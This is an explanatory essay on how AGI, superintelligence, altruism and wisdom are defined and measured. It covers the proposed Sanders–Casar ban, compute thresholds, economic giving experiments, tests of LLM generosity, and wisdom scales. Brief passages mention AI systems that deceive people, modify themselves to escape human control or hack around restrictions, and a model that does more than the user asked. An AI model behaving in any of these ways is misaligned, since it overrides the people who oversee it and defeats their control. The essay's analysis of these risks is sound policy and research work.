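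It also warned against crediting Astra with what other systems have done. Within days of the two declarations, OpenAI announced that an AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model more capable than Astra had found the proof, and Astra had formalised and checked it. A contract or a law has to specify whether it applies to a single model or to everything a company can do with all its models.

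Experts who have thought about AGI for decades disagree about Astra too. Musser interviewed several of them for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models, which were general though barely articulate. Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet first. Ben Goertzel finds that Astra does nothing he couldn't do himself, although it works faster. They disagree about what “AGI” means as much as about what Astra can do, so more test results would probably not settle the disagreement.

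### What the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would forbid

Senator Bernie Sanders announced his bill on the day OpenAI released Astra, as Axios reported in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He and Representative Greg Casar introduced it on 23 September. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes the two kinds of system it would permanently ban:

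- a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks;
- a system that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

Individuals who break the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". In their early September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar compare these punishments with the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

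That summary had set a lower threshold, covering any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A system that equals people at 40 of 100 tasks and does worse at the other 60 might meet the summary's wording but not the later one, which requires a system to outperform people at most tasks.

Neither wording specifies which humans the system has to outperform. Suppose a system outperforms the average adult at 80 tasks out of 100, but outperforms the best expert at only 30. It counts as a superintelligence, rather than a legal product, only if the standard is the average adult. Bostrom's definition avoids this problem by specifying "the best human brains" as the standard.

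In September 2025, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill that would have the government assess progress towards superintelligence. Its threshold is much lower than Bostrom's "practically every field" and close to what other people call AGI. According to the legislative database BillTrack50, a Senate bill from July 2025 that would set up a Pentagon committee defines AGI as AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* uses nearly the same words for the systems that Hawley's bill is concerned with, and adds that they can work autonomously for long periods and may modify themselves to escape human control.

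| Source | Term | Comparison with humans |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | AGI | Outperforms them at most economically valuable work |
| Pentagon committee bill | AGI | Could match or exceed them at most cognitive tasks |
| Hawley's bill | Superintelligence | Matches or exceeds them in most domains |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Superintelligence | Exceeds them in most domains or tasks |

So if Brockman is right that Astra is an AGI in the charter's sense, it may well be a superintelligence in the bill's sense. The bill counts only cognitive performance, which should make its threshold easier to reach for a model without a body.

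The word "superintelligence" has since become less informative. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that President Trump told the United Nations he would call AI "superintelligence", because the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake". An executive order of 29 September then required federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the order left the legal definition of AI unchanged. A federal agency may now call its spam filter Super Intelligence, but the bill would not ban the filter, because a court would apply the bill's own definition. Drew McDermott's advice to rename things "G0034" works well for statutes, because a bill that banned "G0034" under the same definition would forbid the same systems.

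The second kind of system is closer to what worries the sponsors, but harder to test for. Testing directly whether a system could disempower humanity would be unsafe, so a prosecutor would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as how well the system hacks into computers or deceives people in a controlled test.

### Whether the ban covers systems already in use

The bill lists six indirect signs of this kind as "superintelligence precursor characteristics". They include a system's capacity to deceive humans, to modify its own functions, and to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The bill would make it illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these characteristics.

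Del Schlangen, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026, argues that this would outlaw AI that companies have already built. The first trait on the list is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Sanders and Casar said in their press release introducing the bill that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, another listed trait. People might disagree about how much acceleration is "great", but Schlangen points out that "automate" has no qualifier. The penalties apply to reckless as well as deliberate violations, so a developer who ignored an obvious risk that a model had one of these traits could be guilty.

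Schlangen's argument seems right about the bill's wording. On a literal reading, even a poker program that bluffs has some capacity to deceive humans, though a court might read the bill more narrowly. The list also makes the definition of superintelligence almost redundant. By reasoning like Good's, a system that beats people in most domains could very probably speed up AI research, so prosecutors could rely on that trait and would rarely need to prove superintelligence.

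The sponsors could reply that they mean to stop development well before the dangerous point. The bill would also pause work on the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has set rules for them. Casar complained in a press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders that advanced AI is "less regulated than the average food truck", and has argued that no other industry gets to decide for itself how much risk to take. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes a researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind who support the bill. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, objects that a ban would delay medical breakthroughs and keep costs high for families.

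A wide safety margin is reasonable if superintelligence could be as dangerous as the sponsors fear, but people need to know where the margin begins. American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, and the bill's general description of a precursor, something that "could lead to" superintelligence, is very vague. A list of tests with pass marks, even strict ones, would give developers clearer warning.

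The bill is now S. 5493 in the Senate. Cappelletti gives it little chance in a Republican-majority Congress. Its sponsors were still promoting it on 1 December, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). It will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it by then. Casar has suggested a "skinny bill" for the next Congress, which would deal only with AI that improves itself. The present bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and doesn't define it.

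### Counting operations instead

For the temporary pause, the bill uses a much more exact definition. It covers systems that developers trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, the individual calculations that a computer performs. A common rule of thumb puts the number at six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) times the number of tokens (the pieces of text it learns from). For a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, that is

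6 × 10¹¹ × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴,

just under the limit. With 17 trillion tokens, the total is 1.02 × 10²⁵, just over it. Two engineers with the same records should get nearly the same answer, and a developer can work it out before training starts.

The European Union's AI Act uses the same number. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk", which brings extra duties such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents. Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that would also limit the computing power used in training.

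Computing power is only a proxy for what a model can do. Astra's score on the ARC games depended heavily on the harness, although the number of operations used to train it stayed the same. Better methods also let developers build equally capable models with less computing power. If the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today could be matched in three years by one that takes about 4 × 10²⁴, which a fixed limit of 10²⁵ would not cover.

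Many countries use a similar proxy for drunk driving, a limit on blood alcohol, although some people drive worse than others after two glasses of wine. That limit works partly because drivers who drink less to stay under it also drive more safely. A limit on operations is more vulnerable to Goodhart's law, because a developer can stay under it by finding better training data or training a small model to imitate a large one, and the result may be just as dangerous.

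### Leaving the decision to a named body

Experts can notice when a small model is unexpectedly dangerous, or when a large one is harmless. Hawley's bill would let a cabinet secretary propose a new definition of an advanced system. The EU's rules combine a threshold with case-by-case judgment. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it does not pose a systemic risk, and the European Commission can classify models below it as posing one, or change the threshold. Sanders and Casar's bill would also require companies to submit their plans for advanced systems to the new department, and to get its approval before releasing those systems to the public.

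A named body always reaches a verdict, but this doesn't solve the problem of definition, because a different body might have reached the opposite verdict. Suppose 40% of all qualified experts think that a certain system is an AGI, and someone picks five of them at random to decide by majority vote. The chance that at least three of the five will say yes is about 32%. Two panels picked this way would reach different verdicts about 43% of the time (2 × 0.32 × 0.68), even with the same evidence.

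OpenAI and Microsoft could accept that because both had agreed to abide by the panel's decision. But a defendant facing 20 years in prison has made no such agreement, and may have built the system before the panel met. A government that wanted to rely on expert judgement could first give several panels the same evidence about existing models and see how often the panels agree.

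## "More altruistic than" in economics

Economists have an exact definition of "more altruistic than", based on how much of their own money people would give up to make someone else richer. With it, they can compare two people's altruism without a panel of experts and without deciding how much someone must give to count as an altruist. The comparison would mean little if people gave money away haphazardly, so economists first had to find out whether giving follows a pattern.

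### Whether giving follows consistent preferences

Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, asked 176 economics students to divide tokens between themselves and an anonymous fellow student. In one decision, each of 40 tokens was worth 3 points to the student who kept it but 1 point to the other person, so giving one point cost three. In another, the values were reversed. Each student made 8 or 11 decisions, and the experimenters paid out one of them, chosen at random, at ten cents a point. On average, students gave more when giving cost them less.

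| Points lost for each point given | Average share of tokens given away |
|---|---|
| 4 | 8.5% |
| 3 | 20% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 1/3 | 32% |
| 1/4 | 37% |

Andreoni and Miller also checked whether each student's choices were consistent, because averages can hide erratic individuals. Suppose a student gives away 35 of the 40 tokens when each is worth three points if kept and one if given away. The student gets 15 points and the other person gets 35. When each token is instead worth one point if kept and three if given away, the same student gives away only 5, so the student gets 35 points and the other person gets 15. In the first decision, the student could have had 36 points and left the other person 28, which is better for both than the second result. In the second decision, the student could have had 28 points and left the other person 36, which is better for both than the first result. So the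 student seems to prefer each result to the other, which is inconsistent.

The rule against such circles is the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP. If someone's choices obey it, they could all have come from a single utility function, a formula that assigns a number to every division of money. Eighteen of the 176 students broke the rule, only three of them by more than a small margin. Simulated students who chose at random broke it 78% of the time over 8 decisions and 95% over 11, so the real students could easily have broken it too.

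People make more mistakes when they make more decisions. *Revealed social preferences* (Dolgopolov and Freer, 2018) reanalysed a study in which 76 Berkeley students made 50 decisions each, and found that no more than 16% were perfectly consistent. If we ignore up to a tenth of each student's decisions as mistakes, the figure rises to 76%. By the same standard, the figure was 91% in a British study in which each person made 11 decisions.

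People can make consistent choices without being generous. Of Andreoni and Miller's students, 40 kept everything every time, 25 always made the two payoffs equal, and 11 gave the tokens to whoever would get more points for them. Most of the others came close to one of these patterns. The patterns also had some predictive value. In an earlier experiment, people playing the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by betraying the other, had cooperated 20% of the time. The students' preferences implied a rate between 6% and 22%, a wide range that includes the observed rate.

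### Comparing two people at every division of money

Cox, Friedman and Sadiraj (2008), in *Revealed Altruism*, turned such preferences into a ranking. Let m be my money and y be yours. My willingness to pay is the amount of my own money I would give up to increase yours by one dollar. If u is my utility function, it is

WTP(m, y) = (∂u/∂y) / (∂u/∂m),

the value to me of a little more money for you, divided by the value to me of a little more for myself. Person A is more altruistic than person B if A's willingness to pay is at least as high as B's at every division of money.

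Suppose A and B have utility functions of the form m × yᵗ, where t is 1/2 for A and 1/4 for B. Their willingness to pay is then t × m/y. With $8 for themselves and $2 for the other person, A would pay up to $2 to give the other person one more dollar, and B would pay up to $1. A would pay twice as much as B at any other division too, so A is more altruistic.

If each of them has $10 to share, they will keep handing over money until giving another dollar is worth exactly a dollar to them. This happens when t × m = y, and since m + y = 10,

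y = 10t / (1 + t).

A gives away $3.33 and B gives away $2. Doubling or squaring either utility function wouldn't change these results, because the person would still make the same choices and have the same willingness to pay. This measure is in dollars per dollar, so its ratios are meaningful, unlike those of IQ scores, and we can say that A would pay twice as much as B.

This relation is only a partial order, because some people are generous in one situation and not in another. In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a utility function for people who dislike inequality. The parameter α is how much they mind having less than the other person, and β is how much they mind having more. Their willingness to pay for each extra dollar the other person gets is β/(1 − β) when they are ahead and −α/(1 + α) when they are behind. If both parameters are 0.5, it is 1 when they are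 ahead and −1/3 when they are behind, which means that when behind they would pay up to 33 cents to make the other person a dollar poorer.

| Person | Willingness to pay when ahead | Willingness to pay when behind |
|---|---|---|
| Cares only about the total | 1 | 1 |
| Dislikes inequality | 1 | −1/3 |
| Always pays 20 cents | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Selfish | 0 | 0 |

The person who cares only about the total is more altruistic than the other three, and the person who always pays 20 cents is more altruistic than the selfish one. But the person who dislikes inequality can't be ranked against the selfish person or the one who always pays 20 cents, because they are more generous than both when ahead and more spiteful than both when behind.

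Some students showed such spite in an experiment. Andreoni and Miller gave 34 of their students fixed numbers of tokens and let them choose how much each token would be worth, from 0 to 10 cents. A student with 10 tokens, facing someone with 130, could cut the value from 10 cents to 6, which would cost the student 40 cents and the other person $5.20. Eight of the 34 chose a value below the maximum at least once, mostly when they had fewer tokens than the other person.

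We can often still rank two people by comparing them only in the situations that matter. Cox and colleagues allow for this by defining "more altruistic than" for any chosen set of divisions. Suppose a foundation wants to know which of two people would be the more generous donor. If its donors are always richer than its recipients, it can ignore what either person would do if they were poorer than the recipient.

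Even a limited comparison covers infinitely many divisions, so nobody can test them all. Dolgopolov and Freer worked out what we can conclude from a finite number of choices. Suppose two people face the same decisions and one always gives at least as much as the other. Suppose also that each person's choices fit the assumption that people will pay more to help others as they themselves get richer. Then there are preferences that fit all the choices and make the first person more altruistic. This shows only that the choices are compatible with the ranking, since the two might behave differently at a division nobody tried. The assumption about wealth also excludes many people. Even with an allowance for mistakes, only 12 of the 76 Berkeley students satisfied it, compared with 69 of the 89 people in the British study.

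### How other people's behaviour changes the ranking

People's preferences can become more or less altruistic depending on how others have treated them. Cox and colleagues tested this with data from an investment game in which two people start with $10 each. The first can send some of it to the second, the experimenter triples whatever they send, and the second can return as much of the tripled amount as they like. In 32 pairs the first person decided how much to send. In another 32 the experimenter gave the second person the same options, so the first person deserved no credit for them. The second person returned about 58 cents more for each extra dollar sent when the first person had decided, but this effect disappeared when the experimenter had set the options.

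Their own experiment was a more precise test. Two students played rival firms, and each earned their output multiplied by 24 minus the total output of both. The first student chose an output, and the second saw it and responded. If the first chose 9, the second had these options, among others:

| Second student's output | Second student's points | First student's points |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 54 | 81 |
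| 7 | 56 | 72 |
| 8 | 56 | 63 |
| 9 | 54 | 54 |

The second student loses 2 points by producing 6 instead of 7, and the first gains 9. The second student also loses 2 points by producing 9 instead of 8, but then the first loses 9.

Sometimes the first student chose between 6 and 9, which made 9 the greedy choice. At other times the options were 9 and 12, which made 9 the considerate one. The second student had the same options after a 9 in both cases, but the 24 students in this role were less kind when 9 had been the greedy choice. Their willingness to pay was almost 8 cents per dollar lower on average.

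"More altruistic than" is therefore a relation between preferences, and a person's preferences can change from day to day. To compare two people fairly, we have to make sure that others have treated them equally well. Even then, Ann might be more altruistic than Ben after people have been kind to them both, but less altruistic after people have cheated them both.

### Letting the recipient judge

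By Cox and colleagues' definition, someone who values the recipient's money more is more altruistic, even if the recipient would rather not have it. Dziewulski and Woźny (2026), in *On pure altruism*, instead judge choices by the recipient's preferences. They describe a parent who knows exactly what a child prefers and makes a choice that affects the child. One parent is more altruistic than another if the child likes the first parent's choice at least as much as the second's, whatever the options and the child's preferences are.

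Suppose two parents with the same tastes are choosing a family outing. Each gives 3 points to their own first choice, 2 to their second and 1 to their third, and scores the child's ranking the same way. One parent then halves the child's points, and the other doubles them.

| Outing | Parent's points | Child's points | Total with half weight | Total with double weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Museum | 3 | 1 | 3.5 | 5 |
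| Zoo | 2 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Beach | 1 | 3 | 2.5 | 7 |

The first parent chooses the museum and the second chooses the beach, which the child prefers. Dziewulski and Woźny show that if two parents have the same tastes and decide this way, the one who gives more weight to the child's ranking is always more altruistic.

Dziewulski and Woźny then use "more altruistic than" to define an altruist as a parent who is at least as altruistic as someone with the same tastes who ignores the child completely. They prove that this is equivalent to following the Pareto principle, which requires the parent to prefer one option to another whenever both the parent's own tastes and the child's preferences favour it. If both like the zoo better than the beach, an altruist never picks the beach when the zoo is available.

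This is a very low threshold. Even a parent who ignores the child meets it, because someone who always follows their own tastes never goes against a preference they share with the child. Knowing that someone is an altruist in this sense, we can conclude only that they aren't acting out of spite. We learn much more from knowing that one person is more altruistic than another.

The two definitions can give different answers about gifts of money. Suppose a recipient hates to be richer than the giver. The recipient's satisfaction is their own money, minus 1.5 times the amount by which they are ahead or 0.2 times the amount by which they are behind. If the giver has $10 to share, the recipient's satisfaction is −2 with nothing, 5 with an equal split, and 10 − 15 = −5 with the whole $10. Giving everything looks extremely altruistic if we measure altruism by the size of the gift, but it leaves this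 recipient worse off than giving nothing.

Dziewulski and Woźny conclude that donations can be a poor measure of altruism, though they admit that such strong guilt is unlikely. They also show that the disagreement mostly concerns spiteful givers. If both givers are altruists who want money for themselves, the more altruistic one gives at least as much, whatever the recipient's preferences. So gifts remain a usable measure in ordinary cases.

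### What the rankings leave out

Both definitions are based only on people's choices, so they can't distinguish someone who gives out of concern from someone who wants to look generous. Andreoni and Miller mention two studies in which not even the experimenters could find out who had given what. People gave away an average of 9% and 15% in those studies, compared with 23% in Andreoni and Miller's. Some of the usual generosity in these experiments may therefore be meant to impress the experimenter. An engineer may not care about a system's motives if it will always work under the same conditions, but motives help us predict what it will do when the conditions change, for example when nobody is watching.

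A second gap is that Dziewulski and Woźny's ranking doesn't distinguish what people want from what is good for them. In the ranking, nobody is more altruistic than a person who adopts the recipient's preferences. Such a person would give a gambling addict another loan if the addict asked for one. A friend who refused and offered to help with the rent instead couldn't rank higher, although many of us would call the friend kinder. Developers who train AI systems on people's ratings face the same problem, because people sometimes give high ratings to answers that are bad for them.

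We could try to fix this by using the preferences the recipient would have if they were calm and well informed. The theorems would still hold, but the ranking would be harder to apply. We can ask a child which of two outings they prefer, but we can't ask the addict what they would want if they were calmer, and two observers may disagree about the answer.

Another problem with the ranking is that it can't compare most people who ignore the recipient's wishes. Dziewulski and Woźny prove that if recipients might want anything at all, two such people can't be ranked unless they have exactly the same preferences. Suppose one doctor always chooses the treatment that cures and another always chooses the one that harms, whatever their patients want. A patient who wanted to be harmed would prefer the second doctor, so neither doctor ranks higher. If we consider only patients who want to get better,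 the first doctor ranks higher, which matches common sense, but then somebody has to decide which preferences to leave out.

Both rankings also compare how people treat a single recipient, whereas kindness in ordinary life often involves several people whose interests conflict. A treasurer who steals from a charity to help a friend might rank very high if we considered only the friend. Rankings can also differ from one recipient to another. Suppose A would pay 50 cents to give a neighbour a dollar but only 10 cents to give a dollar to a stranger abroad, while B would pay 30 cents in either case. A is more altruistic towards the neighbour and B towards the stranger. To say who is more altruistic overall, we would have to decide how much each recipient counts, just as we had to weigh mathematics against writing to decide which AI system is smarter.

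The definitions are still useful despite these gaps. If two people are equally well informed, have the same single recipient and differ only in how much they would sacrifice, the one who would sacrifice more is kinder in an ordinary sense. But altruism of this kind is only one part of benevolence, which also requires knowing what would help and being fair to everyone affected.

### Giving games with AI models

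In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment with eight language models, telling each that it had some money and asking it to divide the money with another participant. Most of the models usually chose an equal split, whereas people give away about 28% on average. Qwen was more selfish than the others, while Grok, Gemini and Llama often gave away more than half.

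These results don't yet show that the models are more altruistic than people. A student who gives away a token loses money, but a language model loses nothing by writing "I give you $5", so its answer may not measure a willingness to pay. The answers also depended on details that shouldn't matter. Gemini was far more generous when the researchers called the currency "BTC" than when they called it "Bitcoin". Several models gave more when they received the standing instructions that DeepSeek had written for its chatbot. Claude and DeepSeek's model, however, almost always chose an equal split.

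*Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) estimates the parameters of Fehr and Schmidt's formula for Google's Gemma, with α at about 0.454 and β at about 0.542. By the formulas above, Gemma would pay up to $1.18 to give the other player a dollar when it is ahead, and up to 31 cents to take a dollar away from the other player when it is behind. The second figure is doubtful because a player with that α should reject any offer below about 24% of the money, but Gemma accepted every positive offer.

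Asking language models how altruistic they are is not a good substitute for watching what they do. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) compared 24 models on forced choices. On average, they chose the altruistic option 66% of the time, with individual models ranging from 48% to 85%. The models' ratings of their own altruism correlated only .36 with these choices, which could easily be due to chance in a sample of 24.

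Even their choices in giving tests may not predict what they do elsewhere. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, gave versions of Gemma, Muse and Qwen fifteen tests, many adapted from experiments on human giving. All three models weighted their own money and the other person's about equally, which amounts to a willingness to pay of about 1. The same models then played three games in which their own interests could conflict with those of a partner or the environment. In one, each token a player contributes returns less than a token to that player but more than a token to the two players combined. In all three games, the models' choices implied a willingness to pay close to zero.

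The models' behaviour in one game helped to predict their behaviour in the others, so they were not simply erratic. Perhaps they treated the games as contests to win and the giving tests as questions about fairness. Their behaviour also depended heavily on instructions. In the games, the models gave the other player's money about 93% of the weight when Abels and colleagues told them to care only about that money, and about 5% when told to care only about their own. An engineer who wants to know which of two models is more altruistic should therefore test both with the instructions they will have in use, on tasks that resemble their future work.

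## Scales of wisdom

Someone who wants to help a friend also has to work out what would help, and we tend to call people wise when they are good at this. Psychologists have tried to measure wisdom since the 1980s. Some ask people for advice about a difficult problem, and trained raters score the answers. Others ask people to describe themselves in a questionnaire, or to recall how they handled a recent conflict. These methods often rank the same people differently.

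### Thinking aloud about a stranger's problem

Paul Baltes, Ursula Staudinger and their colleagues in Berlin treated wisdom as expertise in how to live, like a grandmaster's expertise in chess. In their method, called the Berlin wisdom paradigm, an interviewer describes a problem and the participant thinks aloud about it. In one problem, a 15-year-old girl wants to get married right away, and the participant says what she should consider and do. Trained raters then score the transcript from 1 to 7 on each of five criteria.

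| Criterion | What might earn a high score in the girl's case |
|---|---|
| Factual knowledge about life | Knowing how teenagers' feelings and plans tend to change |
| Procedural knowledge about life | Knowing how to raise the subject without making her defensive |
| Lifespan contextualism | Asking about her circumstances, such as a serious illness or the loss of her parents |
| Relativism of values | Considering that she may have grown up with different values |
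| Recognition and management of uncertainty | Admitting that nobody knows how the marriage would turn out, and planning for that |

A participant who says only that it is crazy for a girl to marry at 15 and that someone must forbid it gets a low score. A high scorer may also think it is usually a mistake, but considers when it might not be and how to talk to the girl.

Each rater scores only one criterion, so a good impression on one doesn't influence the scores on the others. The ratings' reliability is typically about .7 to .9 for a single criterion, which is high for judgements of this kind. But the raters agree partly because they have all learned the same criteria, and they could all be applying a poor definition of wisdom.

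One way to check the definition is to test people whom others already consider wise. Baltes and his colleagues did this in 1995 and found that these people did about as well as clinical psychologists, who had scored highest in earlier studies. This is encouraging, but high scores may partly reflect a professional way of speaking, since psychologists wrote the criteria and clinical psychologists talk about other people's problems as part of their job.

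Baltes also used the scores to count wise answers. In a 1990 study of 60 professionals, he and Jacqui Smith classed only 5% of 240 answers as wise. That percentage depends on the cutoff they chose, which doesn't affect how the answers rank.

### Why wise people may not say so

The sociologist Monika Ardelt objected that the Berlin method measures what people know about life, while wisdom is a quality of the person. Someone can give excellent advice about marriage and treat their own husband badly. Her Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale, published in 2003, is a questionnaire with 39 items about understanding life, seeing things from several perspectives, and feeling compassion. For example, people rate how far they agree that they try to look at all sides of a problem, or that "ignorance is bliss", where agreement lowers their score.

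A questionnaire takes minutes and needs no raters, but it is a poor way to measure wisdom. Wise people are supposed to know their limits, so they may rate themselves more harshly than fools do. People can misjudge their height too, but being tall doesn't make them underestimate it. In the earlier formula M = G + E, M is the questionnaire score, G is wisdom and E is how much people flatter themselves. If each extra point of wisdom lowers E by half a point, two people's scores will differ by only half as much as their wisdom does. If it lowers E by more than a point, the wiser person will get the lower score.

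In a 2018 study of 4,463 people, Justin Brienza, Igor Grossmann and their colleagues found that people's general descriptions of their own wisdom were related to several biases, including self-deception and the wish to make a good impression. The team also asked people to recall a specific recent conflict and say what they had thought and done, for example whether they had considered the other person's point of view. These answers appeared free of the same biases, although people can still misremember a quarrel in their own favour.

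The study also found that people are only modestly consistent in how wisely they reason from one situation to another. In 2014 Grossmann and Ethan Kross reported an example they called Solomon's paradox, after the biblical king who gave famous advice but managed his own life badly. People reasoned more wisely about a friend whose partner had cheated than about being cheated on themselves. The gap disappeared when they thought about their own case as an outsider would. People may therefore reason at their wisest on the Berlin problems, which are about strangers.

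### How far the measures agree

In 2013 Judith Glück and her colleagues gave the Berlin test and three questionnaires, including Ardelt's, to 47 people whom others had nominated as wise and 123 who had not been nominated. The questionnaires correlated moderately with one another but only weakly with the Berlin test, and no measure was clearly the best. Correlations between questionnaires and rated performance are usually below .3. Two measures that correlate at .2 will rank two randomly chosen people in the same order only 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Independently designed sets of mental tests correlate far more strongly with one another.

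Wisdom scores are also only modestly related to intelligence. In a 1997 study of 125 adults by Staudinger and her colleagues, intelligence accounted for about 2% of the variation in Berlin scores beyond what other factors, such as personality and style of thinking, explained. So the Berlin test is not just another intelligence test. That doesn't show that it measures wisdom, because a handwriting test might be just as weakly related to intelligence.

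Whether wisdom scores go with well-being depends on how wisdom is measured. Ardelt's high scorers report more purpose in life and fewer symptoms of depression, but a cheerful view of oneself could improve all of these answers. On the Berlin test, Ute Kunzmann and Baltes found that high scorers reported fewer negative feelings but also less cheerfulness. Grossmann and his colleagues had raters score how 241 Americans reasoned about social conflicts, and in 2013 they reported that wiser reasoning went with greater life satisfaction and better relationships, while intelligence did not. This is some of the best evidence that a wisdom score predicts something outside the test. The correlations were not strong, though, and contented people may find it easier to be fair to others.

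### Whether a swindler can be wise

Low correlations are less surprising if researchers are measuring different things under one name. In 2019 Grossmann, Ardelt and other researchers met in Toronto to look for common ground. Their paper, *The Science of Wisdom in a Polarized World* (2020), describes wisdom as morally grounded excellence in thinking about social life. One component, "perspectival metacognition", means monitoring and adjusting one's thinking by considering several viewpoints, admitting what one doesn't know, and adapting to the context. The other, moral aspirations, includes balancing one's own interests with other people's, seeking the truth, and caring about humanity.

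The moral component is the more controversial of the two. A skilled swindler considers the victim's point of view, knows that the plan may fail, and adapts when it does. Most people would call this swindler cunning rather than wise, which is a good reason to include moral aims in the definition of wisdom. The psychologist Robert Sternberg had already included them in the 1990s, when he defined wisdom as using one's abilities for a common good. Pathak, in an essay on artificial wisdom, goes further and calls intelligence a "logic generator" and wisdom an "ethic generator".

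But including moral aims makes wisdom harder to measure, because raters with different values may score the same aim differently. Pathak suggests measuring ethical consistency, which avoids that problem, but a consistently callous adviser would score well. A single score that included good aims would also make it hard to find out whether considering other viewpoints leads people to behave better.

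It seems best to report reasoning and aims separately. An adviser who reasons better than another and also has better aims is wiser on either definition. Someone who prefers a kind but muddled adviser to a perceptive swindler can still say so without pretending that the muddled one reasons well.

### Wise machines

People already describe AI systems in these terms. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) says OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has very high intelligence and "very low wisdom". In his experience, the model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and often does more than it was asked to do.

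In *Imagining and building wise machines* (2024), Johnson, Karimi, Grossmann and colleagues hope to fix such failures through metacognition. They see wisdom as a set of strategies for problems that analysis alone can't solve. Some are rules of thumb for the problem itself. Others are metacognitive strategies for deciding which rule to trust, when to ask someone else, and when to admit ignorance. For example, a medical chatbot may know that most headaches need only rest and that a few are emergencies. With metacognition, it would notice that it hasn't asked how suddenly the headache began. Johnson and colleagues think better metacognition would make AI more reliable in unfamiliar situations, easier to understand, more cooperative and safer.

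Part of metacognition is easy to measure. Imagine that two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, but one says it is 90% sure of every answer and the other says 60%. A standard way to compare them is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The overconfident model scores

0.6 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.33,

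and the other scores 0.24, which is better because lower scores mean smaller errors. The two models know equally much, but the second has a more accurate view of how much it knows. This only works for questions with known answers, which the 15-year-old's problem doesn't have.

Giving a language model the Berlin problems would be easy, but a high score might be weak evidence of wisdom. Psychologists have published the five criteria and examples of good answers, and a model can learn from them to mention culture, values and uncertainty in every reply. Discussing different value systems when someone asks whether to drink bleach would follow the criteria but be foolish. Training the model to please the raters would make this problem worse.

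### Whether wisdom differs from good reasoning

*Tentatively against making AIs 'wise'*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that we should not want wise machines yet. It was an entry in a competition that defined wisdom as thinking and planning that is good at avoiding large-scale errors. The essay objects that this definition hardly distinguishes wisdom from good reasoning and would fit a competent logistics expert. It proposes instead that wisdom is the ability to form good views about important topics intuitively.

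The essay compares wisdom to one part of AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. This part, a network trained on huge numbers of games, proposes promising moves almost instantly, while another part searches through possible continuations. Like wisdom, the network can pick out a good move but can't explain why it is good. If an early AGI gave advice in this way, people would have to take it on trust, which would be dangerous if the AGI's aims were slightly wrong. The essay favors a "Peter Singer AI", named after the philosopher, which argues step by step so that people can check its reasoning, over a "Dalai Lama AI", whose insights are hard to verify.

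This argument depends on how wisdom is defined. In the Berlin paradigm and in Grossmann's studies, raters score people's stated reasoning, so someone who gave the right answer without explaining it would score badly. A machine that was wise in that sense would be easier to check than an intuitive one. But the danger would remain, because the reasons a model gives may not be the ones that led to its answer. The essay makes the same point about people, who often form a view first and justify it later.

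### A test of judgement about research

Knowing which research is worth doing is a narrower kind of judgement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models share experienced researchers' preferences among proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, such as why a defence that does well on tests fails against new attacks. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

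The table shows how often a researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question matched that of a researcher from the other pair, broken down by the first researcher's confidence.

| Confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Overall, the experts agreed about as often as they would by chance, and discussion didn't change that. They agreed clearly more often than chance only when the first researcher felt strongly after the discussion, which happened in fewer than a fifth of the comparisons. Baig and colleagues therefore built their test from 92 pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers agree with that researcher's choice on these pairs 77% of the time.

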